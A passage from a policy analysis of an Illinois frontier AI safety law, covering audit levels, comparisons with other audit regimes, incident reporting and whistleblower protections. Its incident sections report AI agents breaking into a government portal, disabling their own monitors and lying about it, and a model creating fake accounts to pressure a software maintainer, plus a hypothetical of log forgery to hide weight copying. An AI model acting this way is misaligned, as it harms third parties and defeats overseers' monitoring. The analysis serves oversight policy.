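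| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, a few internal documents, written assurances | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to a system's internals, extensive documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
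| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, all relevant decisions and staff, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

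The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One example it gives of an AAL-2 conclusion is that a company followed its "release gate" (the checks a model must pass before launch) for a particular deployment, which is close to what an Illinois auditor has to decide. The price also seems manageable. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, and the Act does not require audits of smaller companies.

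An Illinois audit might not reach AAL-2, though, because the Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or rerun tests. An auditor who did neither would rely on the company's word more than AAL-2 allows. The audit also seems unable to reach AAL-3, because that level requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also warn about *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a whole company from accurate findings about one part of it. For example, an auditor might confirm every step in the release of a popular chatbot without learning that the company's researchers were using a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Part of the proposed remedy is to examine how the company uses its computing power. If the records show a large training run that no one has mentioned, the auditor can ask what it produced.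 An Illinois auditor would have good reason to ask, because the safety framework must cover internal use.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain and acknowledge that some fields would not consider AAL-1 an audit at all. They considered only the two lower levels practical in the near term, and at those levels auditors are more likely to catch mistakes than deliberate fraud. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that might carry out audits, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in how much auditing there is.

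But they want auditors to be supervised, through an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Act provides for neither the program nor the oversight body.

### The trade groups' objections

Ninia Linero, representing the technology trade association TechNet, told a committee on May 20 that Illinois would be making private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about compliance "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", as Schweikert reported. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told The Center Square that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models.

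Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, wrote to lawmakers on the morning of the House vote asking them to oppose the bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards".

Supporters can point to the final text, which requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience with technical safety experts. This addresses the worry that anyone could be an auditor, but not Linero's objection, because even a competent auditor has no agreed standard to apply.

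A compliance audit requires less judgment than Linero suggests, because much of it concerns questions of fact. But she is right that harder cases require judgment, such as deciding whether one missed test rules out substantial compliance. A state agency or professional body could make these cases easier by publishing examples of how auditors should treat them.

The complaint about exposing sensitive systems is weaker. The developer chooses its auditor and can require the auditor to work on its premises. METR (2026) says it already protects such secrets by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Google, which Chamber of Progress lists as a partner, gave METR access to its internal models for the Frontier Risk Report.

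Representative Didech answered the doubts about feasibility by arguing that several AI companies' support for the bill showed they were able and willing to comply. Their support is decent evidence that an audit is possible, but not that it will be demanding, since companies would presumably find an easy audit even more acceptable.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic may be the closest thing so far to a frontier AI audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits, and METR's work at Anthropic since then has gone further.

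In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic let METR in for a much longer visit, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that companies will drop assessors who criticize them. (Anthropic was not paying METR, so this is only limited evidence about how companies will treat auditors they hire.)

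That visit led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

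METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

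METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Another of METR's main conclusions, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, and companies will probably make similar trade secret claims in Illinois. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.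 It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, months before the company announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

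*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

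An Illinois auditor could do the same kind of work, because the Act gives auditors the unredacted versions of whatever a developer publishes under it. Such audits would be a useful check on misleading statements, though this example would be hard to judge. Anthropic's public claim matched its central estimate, so an auditor might reasonably find it accurate but incomplete. The Act's ban also might not cover the statement, since faster research is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the Act's definition.

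METR's terms on redaction are worth copying. The Act requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions, but does not expressly give the auditor a right to comment on them. A developer and its auditor could agree by contract that the auditor will review the redacted version and state publicly which of its conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

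## What earlier mandatory audits show

The first audits under the Act are not due until 2028. For now, the best evidence about how they might work comes from other laws that require companies to hire auditors: the EU's rules for large online platforms, New York City's law on hiring software, and a pollution audit scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. This is the closest precedent for the Illinois audit, since it also checks whether large technology companies follow safety and transparency rules. OpenAI will probably undergo both audits. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

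The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024. Deloitte counts 178 obligations in that round, though many did not apply to every service. As in Illinois, the companies chose and paid their auditors. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found that almost all chose big accounting firms. EY audited ten services (the paper says nine but lists ten), Deloitte four and KPMG three. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist.

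Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified opinions. A service could get a negative overall opinion even if it failed only a few obligations. The table gives Zornetta's counts for six services and the totals for all 19.

| Service | Auditor | Met | Partly met | Not met | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
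| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |
| All 19 services | | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 110 |

Auditors found full compliance in 89% of their verdicts and partial or complete failure in the other 11%. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the same split for that round.

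So auditors do sometimes give failing results to the companies that pay them. Some also did their own checks. Deloitte applied the methods of Zalando, an online fashion shop, to the company's internal data and got different numbers from the ones Zalando had published.

### What the platform auditors declined to judge

The 110 missing verdicts are more worrying than the failures. About half were missing because auditors had too little evidence. LinkedIn, for instance, had no documented inventory of the systems it used to produce its transparency reports, so Deloitte could not verify some of the figures.

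The other half were missing because the European Commission was already investigating the company. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY did not judge at Facebook for this reason. EY argued that the investigation might turn up contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows an auditor to withhold judgment on these grounds, and points out that an audit is especially useful where regulators already suspect a problem. FTI assessed and criticized X's handling of systemic risks even though X was under investigation.

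The Illinois Act has no exception for matters under investigation either. But if the Attorney General were investigating a developer, an auditor could still make EY's argument, and the public would then learn the least about the most serious allegations.

Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY relied on Meta's definitions of vague terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta took "frequently" to mean at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that its reading was wrong. An Illinois auditor who worked this way would have accepted OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

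EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed, operated and monitored. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three rules about algorithms, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. These auditors had all used ISAE 3000, an international standard for planning audits and gathering evidence on non-financial matters. Illinois auditors could use a similar standard, but it would not cover how to test an AI system.

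Solarova and colleagues give an example of what a review of documents can miss. Researchers created TikTok accounts that never commented on anything, but TikTok still explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only read TikTok's description of this feature would not have noticed that these explanations were false. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. The Illinois equivalent would be to rerun a developer's safety tests.

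### What changed after the first platform audits

A platform that gets a bad report has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. It must also publish this response, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*.

The results improved in the second year. KPMG found that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%, and that negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared. However, 19 of 23 services still received a negative opinion overall. The share of negative opinions also rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can appeal. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits work.

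Readers also can't easily tell how much of the change reflects the platforms' behavior. Wikipedia went from the only service without a negative opinion to the one with the highest share of them. This is partly because its second audit gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG's count applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so a single fault could count several times. Readers of the Illinois audits will face the same difficulty if one auditor lists each missed test as a deviation and another groups them together.

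Even a strict auditor can miss something important. FTI, which Holznagel considers the most critical of the first-round auditors, found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. The Commission disagreed, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over that access. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

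Companies can also ignore an auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, because it still refuses to verify ages across the whole site. By contrast, EY had left several of Facebook's duties unjudged on reporting illegal content, the subject of *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (Euronews, 2026). In both the X and Meta cases, the pressure to change came from the regulator.

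### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

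*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much unspecified, including how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software their auditing firm built to streamline these audits. They also identify problems with the law's approach, including the reliability of the data.

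But the bigger problem was that few employers published an audit at all. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes their discretion as "unfettered". An employer with no audit might not use such software, might have judged its software exempt, or might be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

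*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The Comptroller's auditors also checked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one.

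Illinois is unlikely to repeat this failure on the same scale. Its law uses two numerical thresholds to determine who is covered, and the state has only a handful of companies to watch. Developers must also send their redacted audit reports to the Attorney General, so a missing report from OpenAI or Google would be obvious. New York employers do not have to send their audit reports to the city.

A company near the compute threshold is a harder case because it could decide that it is not covered, and the state might never learn that it was wrong. The Comptroller's findings suggest that the Attorney General should look for such companies instead of waiting for complaints.

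### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat that gives the best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors. Before the experiment, Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

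The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the trial changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
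- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had staff take independent measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the staff found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than the auditors' character or skill.

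The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. More truthful reports might have done little to reduce pollution if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the new system combined them. For example, random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements.

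### How the Illinois audit compares

The Gujarat column below describes the new system, not the one it replaced.

| Feature | Illinois | EU platforms | New York City | Gujarat trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The platform, with a limit of ten consecutive years | The employer or the software's vendor | Random assignment |
| Who pays? | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | The platform, with the same restriction | The employer or vendor | A common pool |
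| Who rechecks the work? | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, though the Commission investigates some of the same issues | Nobody routinely | Technical staff, for a random sample |
| What is published? | A summary and the redacted report | The redacted report and the platform's response | A summary of the results | Nothing required; reports go to the regulator |
| What follows a bad report? | No duty to act on recommendations; the Attorney General can sue over violations | A response within a month; possible fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue | No duty to stop using the tool | The regulator can impose penalties, including closure |

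The Act resembles the system that failed in Gujarat in how it handles the selection and payment of auditors and the rechecking of their work. Its independence rules do not remove an auditor's wish to be rehired. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act also lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely and does not require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

Still, false reporting as widespread as Gujarat's seems unlikely in Illinois. Outsiders would have struggled to notice a false soot reading from one of hundreds of obscure factories. The Illinois reports will be public and will cover a few of the most closely watched companies in the world, whose employees may speak up if a report is wrong. The EU experience seems a better guide to what could go wrong. An auditor might write nothing false but accept the company's definitions, skip disputed questions and avoid testing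 the technology.

Having few potential clients could make the auditors less independent. The act is likely to cover only about five developers at first, so a specialist firm that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder than it was in Gujarat. There are few qualified auditors, some will have conflicts of interest, and a developer might reasonably object to an auditor that had just seen a rival's secrets. Researchers also couldn't learn much from a randomized trial with five companies.

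But rechecking would be easier with so few companies. The state could have a second firm repeat part of every audit, perhaps by choosing ten of the developer's promises and examining the evidence for each. A judgment such as "substantially complied" would be harder to recheck than a soot reading. The second firm would also need access to the developer's records, which the Act does not currently provide for.

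A common pool for audit fees would also be feasible. Large developers already have to share the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could add audit fees to what they pay. Each developer could still help choose its auditor.

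## Reporting critical safety incidents within 72 or 24 hours

Starting on January 1, 2027, Section 15 of the Act requires every frontier developer to report any *critical safety incident* involving its frontier models. These reports can alert people to an emergency, which an annual audit can't do.

### The four kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | Harm required | An event that would not count |
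|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Spies copy the weights, but nobody has been hurt yet |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A model's unsupervised cyberattack does $20 million in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | An agent escapes and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt |
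| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the manner of the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | A model does this in a test designed to elicit it |

Weight theft or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, so an escaped model that destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone probably would not meet the definition.

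The wording on catastrophic risk is slightly circular. The definition covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above the thresholds. Presumably the risk has materialized only once the harm exceeds those thresholds. But if a model helped a terrorist release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and 12 people died, a court might well decide that the risk was catastrophic and that the deaths resulted from it. A developer would be foolish to rely on the narrower reading in a case like that.

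Deception is the only category that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, but it has other conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques, so one that openly breaks through a barrier might not qualify. It must use them against its developer, which excludes deceiving customers or strangers. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A clear example would be a model that forges its activity logs during ordinary research so that staff won't notice it copying its weights to an outside server.

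The exception for tests is sensible because researchers deliberately create situations that could lead models to deceive them. If developers had to report every test that produced deception, they would have a reason to run fewer such tests. However, the exception does not cover everything that happens during testing. If a model hid its abilities in a test of its biology knowledge, the developer could not easily argue that the test was "designed to elicit this behavior".

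### When the clocks start

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The 72 hours are not counted from the incident itself, which the developer may discover much later. The developer also can't delay the deadline by waiting until it is certain or by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.

The Act does not specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. If an engineer sees the evidence on Monday and the legal department hears about it on Thursday, the company would be safest assuming that the period began on Monday.

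Once a developer finds that an incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours. The disclosure must go to an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, which may be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. Davis Wright Tremaine implies that this authority is the state, and a summary by the Illinois Senate Republicans does not name a recipient. But if a model were interfering with a hospital in Ohio, the appropriate authority would probably be in Ohio.

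For example, suppose an automated alert on Friday evening suggests that an agent has been forging its logs. At noon on Saturday, an engineer confirms that it did so to hide an attack on hospital computers. If the Friday alert was too ambiguous to support a reasonable belief, the report to Illinois is due by noon on Tuesday. At 3 p.m. on Sunday, the company discovers that the attack could shut down ventilators. It must then tell an appropriate authority by 3 p.m. on Monday and still report to Illinois by noon on Tuesday.

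The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not qualify until someone was hurt.

### What a report contains and where it goes

A developer sends its report to both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. The state's reporting system must also record whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The Act does not expressly require the developer to explain the cause, identify the victims or describe its response, so a report could be a single paragraph.

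A short report makes sense when a company has only three days to write it. Under the Act, a developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but is not expressly required to. If the first report badly understated the danger, the Attorney General might have to rely on the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Members of the public, including victims and outside researchers, can also file reports, and safety employees have additional channels and protections. An outsider may struggle to explain why an incident qualifies, particularly if it involves deception inside the company. The two offices must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review those from the public. The Act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold.

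The Act sets no deadline for the review and gives neither office new power to make a developer fix or switch off a model. Officials can send a report to the General Assembly, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

The public cannot use the Illinois Freedom of Information Act to obtain incident reports submitted to IEMA-OHS or the Attorney General, even reports written by members of the public. This exemption does not cover a 24-hour disclosure sent only to a local police department, although other exemptions might. A copy sent to a federal agency would be subject to federal records law, which has its own protections for trade secrets.

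The state's yearly report, due by January 1 each year starting in 2029, must include anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents officials have reviewed. An incident from January 2027 might therefore not appear in any official summary for almost two years. Anonymity will also be difficult because there are so few large developers. If there has been only one incident, officials may have to either describe it so vaguely that readers learn very little or risk making the company easy to identify.

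### Three incidents from 2026

The Act was not in force during any of the following events, so this analysis applies its text to what companies and officials have disclosed. It assumes that the models were above the compute threshold.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal early on June 19. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

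OpenAI probably would not have had to report this. The agent carried out something like an unsupervised cyberattack, a kind of conduct included in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the known harm was far below the thresholds. Even if OpenAI had lost control of the agent, nobody died or was injured. The deception category does not seem to fit either, because the agent exploited a weakness in a government server and nothing indicates that it deceived OpenAI.

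OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until September 10. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the unauthorized access and admitted that it should have responded better.

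If the breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to tell Illinois no later than August 15. The Act would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, because developers do not have to notify victims. Nor would it have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach, because the reporting period starts only when a company learns the facts. Section 15 does not require developers to look for incidents. A company's framework must describe how it identifies them, but the company decides how thorough that process is.

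On October 3, an OpenAI agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI discovered another case on October 6. An agent moving a program to a new setup removed its monitor to match the code it was copying, then falsely told the user it had not.

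The October 3 case probably would not be reportable. The agent weakened OpenAI's monitoring during real work, but nothing in the published account suggests it tried to deceive anyone.

The other case is much closer. The agent made a false statement to an OpenAI programmer, which could have kept the company from restoring the monitor. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agent removed the monitor to match other code, and that the false statement came afterward and may have been a mistake. A better argument would be that removing one monitor from one coding job did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

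On the published facts, that argument would probably succeed, but further investigation could change the answer. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. If it found that a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which made the false statement, tended to remove its monitors and lie about it, the risk would look much more serious. The 72 hours would start once the company had enough evidence for a reasonable belief. A cautious developer would report a case like this without waiting to settle the question.

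**The UK test of Claude Mythos 5.** In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests are deliberately permissive, giving the model internet access and disabling some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm but considered the incident serious.

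This probably would not be reportable either. Nobody was hurt. The model did use the fake accounts to deceive a software maintainer, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer, Anthropic, to get around its controls or monitoring.

The exception for tests probably would not apply, because AISI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether a model would deceive its developer. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in the evaluation, explains that AISI had authorized the agents to attack only the simulated networks. AISI named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. If Mythos 5 had forged records to hide its actions from Anthropic, the company might have had to report the forgery even though it happened during a test.

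### Whether the definition is too narrow

None of these incidents would clearly have been reportable, which is a bad sign for a system meant to give early warning. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face breach in July, in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, would have been reportable. That would depend partly on whether the models used deception or broke through without it.

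Other cases would also be missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to others. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Such mistakes can be useful warnings because they happen before anyone is hurt. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

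The most worrying omission is the theft of model weights. A developer cannot undo the theft, because the thief can copy the weights, and an attack using them might come months later. The state would most need a warning during those months, but the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

The state can also learn from large developers' internal-use summaries, which might mention near misses, and from incidents that companies disclose voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, announced in September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The public learns far more from disclosures like these than it would from confidential reports to Illinois. But a company can stop making voluntary disclosures when they become embarrassing, unless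 it has promised them in its framework.

There is still a good case for a narrow definition. A 72-hour deadline suits easily recognized events, such as injuries, much better than strange behavior that may take months to understand. More than two weeks after the October 3 case, OpenAI still had no explanation that satisfied it. If the law required companies to report every sign of misbehavior, they might report many incidents they only partly understood, making the serious ones harder to notice. IEMA-OHS, which is an emergency management agency rather than an AI laboratory, would have to sort through them.

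A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both found incidents by searching old records, which the Act does not require. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to report. This concern is greater because a large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident it knows about, but Section 15 does not penalize it for failing to look.

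Over-reporting is less of a concern when the events to be reported are well defined. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A duty to report serious cases of unauthorized access to other people's systems would therefore have produced only a handful of reports.

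The legislature could also require companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any serious unauthorized access by a model to someone else's computer system. These additions wouldn't make the duty vague, since neither would require proof of injury or a judgment about the model's motives. For more ambiguous behavior, such as the October monitoring cases, a longer deadline and no fines for late reports would give companies time to investigate and less reason to avoid looking for it.

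IEMA-OHS can recommend changes like these in its yearly report. But under the current definition, it may receive few reports of near misses, so it may have little evidence of its own that the definition needs to change.

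## Protections for employees who report risks

Section 20 of the Act bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing safety staff when they report certain dangers and violations. These employees may know about a near miss that the company doesn't have to report, or a test that the company promised but never ran.

### Who can report, and what

Section 20 protects *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities or a security engineer who guards model weights, but not a recruiter who overhears a discussion of such a risk. The Act is less clear about people with partial responsibility, such as a product manager who approves launches.

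Didech's earlier bill protected all employees. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments that similarly narrowed eligibility in California. Safety staff are the most likely to notice a serious danger, but other employees may notice one too. In October 2026, for example, an agent misled an OpenAI programmer about a missing monitor, and that programmer might not have been a covered employee.

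A covered employee can report two kinds of information. The first is information that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Evidence that a particular model can help users make a pathogen, and that its filters have stopped working, would probably be specific enough, but a general worry that AI is advancing too fast would not.

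The second is that the developer has violated the Act, whether or not anyone is in danger. Examples include filing an incident report late and making a misleading claim about a model's risks. From 2028, when the framework duty begins, they will also include a large developer breaking a commitment in its safety framework.

The first kind partly fills the gap in the incident rules on stolen weights. If a security engineer had good evidence that thieves were planning to use a copied model in a mass-casualty attack, Section 20 would probably protect her for warning the state before anyone was hurt.

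The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger or violation, but she does not have to be right. For example, she might find that a model's activity logs vanished just after it tried to get around a restriction, and conclude that the model deleted them. She should still be protected if the cause was a failed disk. An employee who passed on a rumor without any evidence might not be protected.

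### Who can receive a report

Section 20 lists five recipients for employees' reports: IEMA-OHS, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An in-house lawyer who investigates complaints might not be on the list, since she may be neither a covered employee nor someone with authority over the employee making the report.

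Section 20 also does not expressly protect employees who report to journalists, state legislators, outside evaluators such as METR, or the company's annual auditor. Leaving out the auditor is strange, because an employee who told the auditor about a skipped safety test would be helping the audit work as the legislature intended.

Covered employees can use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, so they don't have to work out which official to approach. The Act sets no deadline for the state to act on their reports.

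### Contracts and notices

A developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The ban on enforcement matters because many employees will have signed confidentiality agreements before the Act takes effect. A developer could keep such an agreement but not use it to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. Section 20 also bars developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by the Illinois Whistleblower Act, an older law that covers employers generally.

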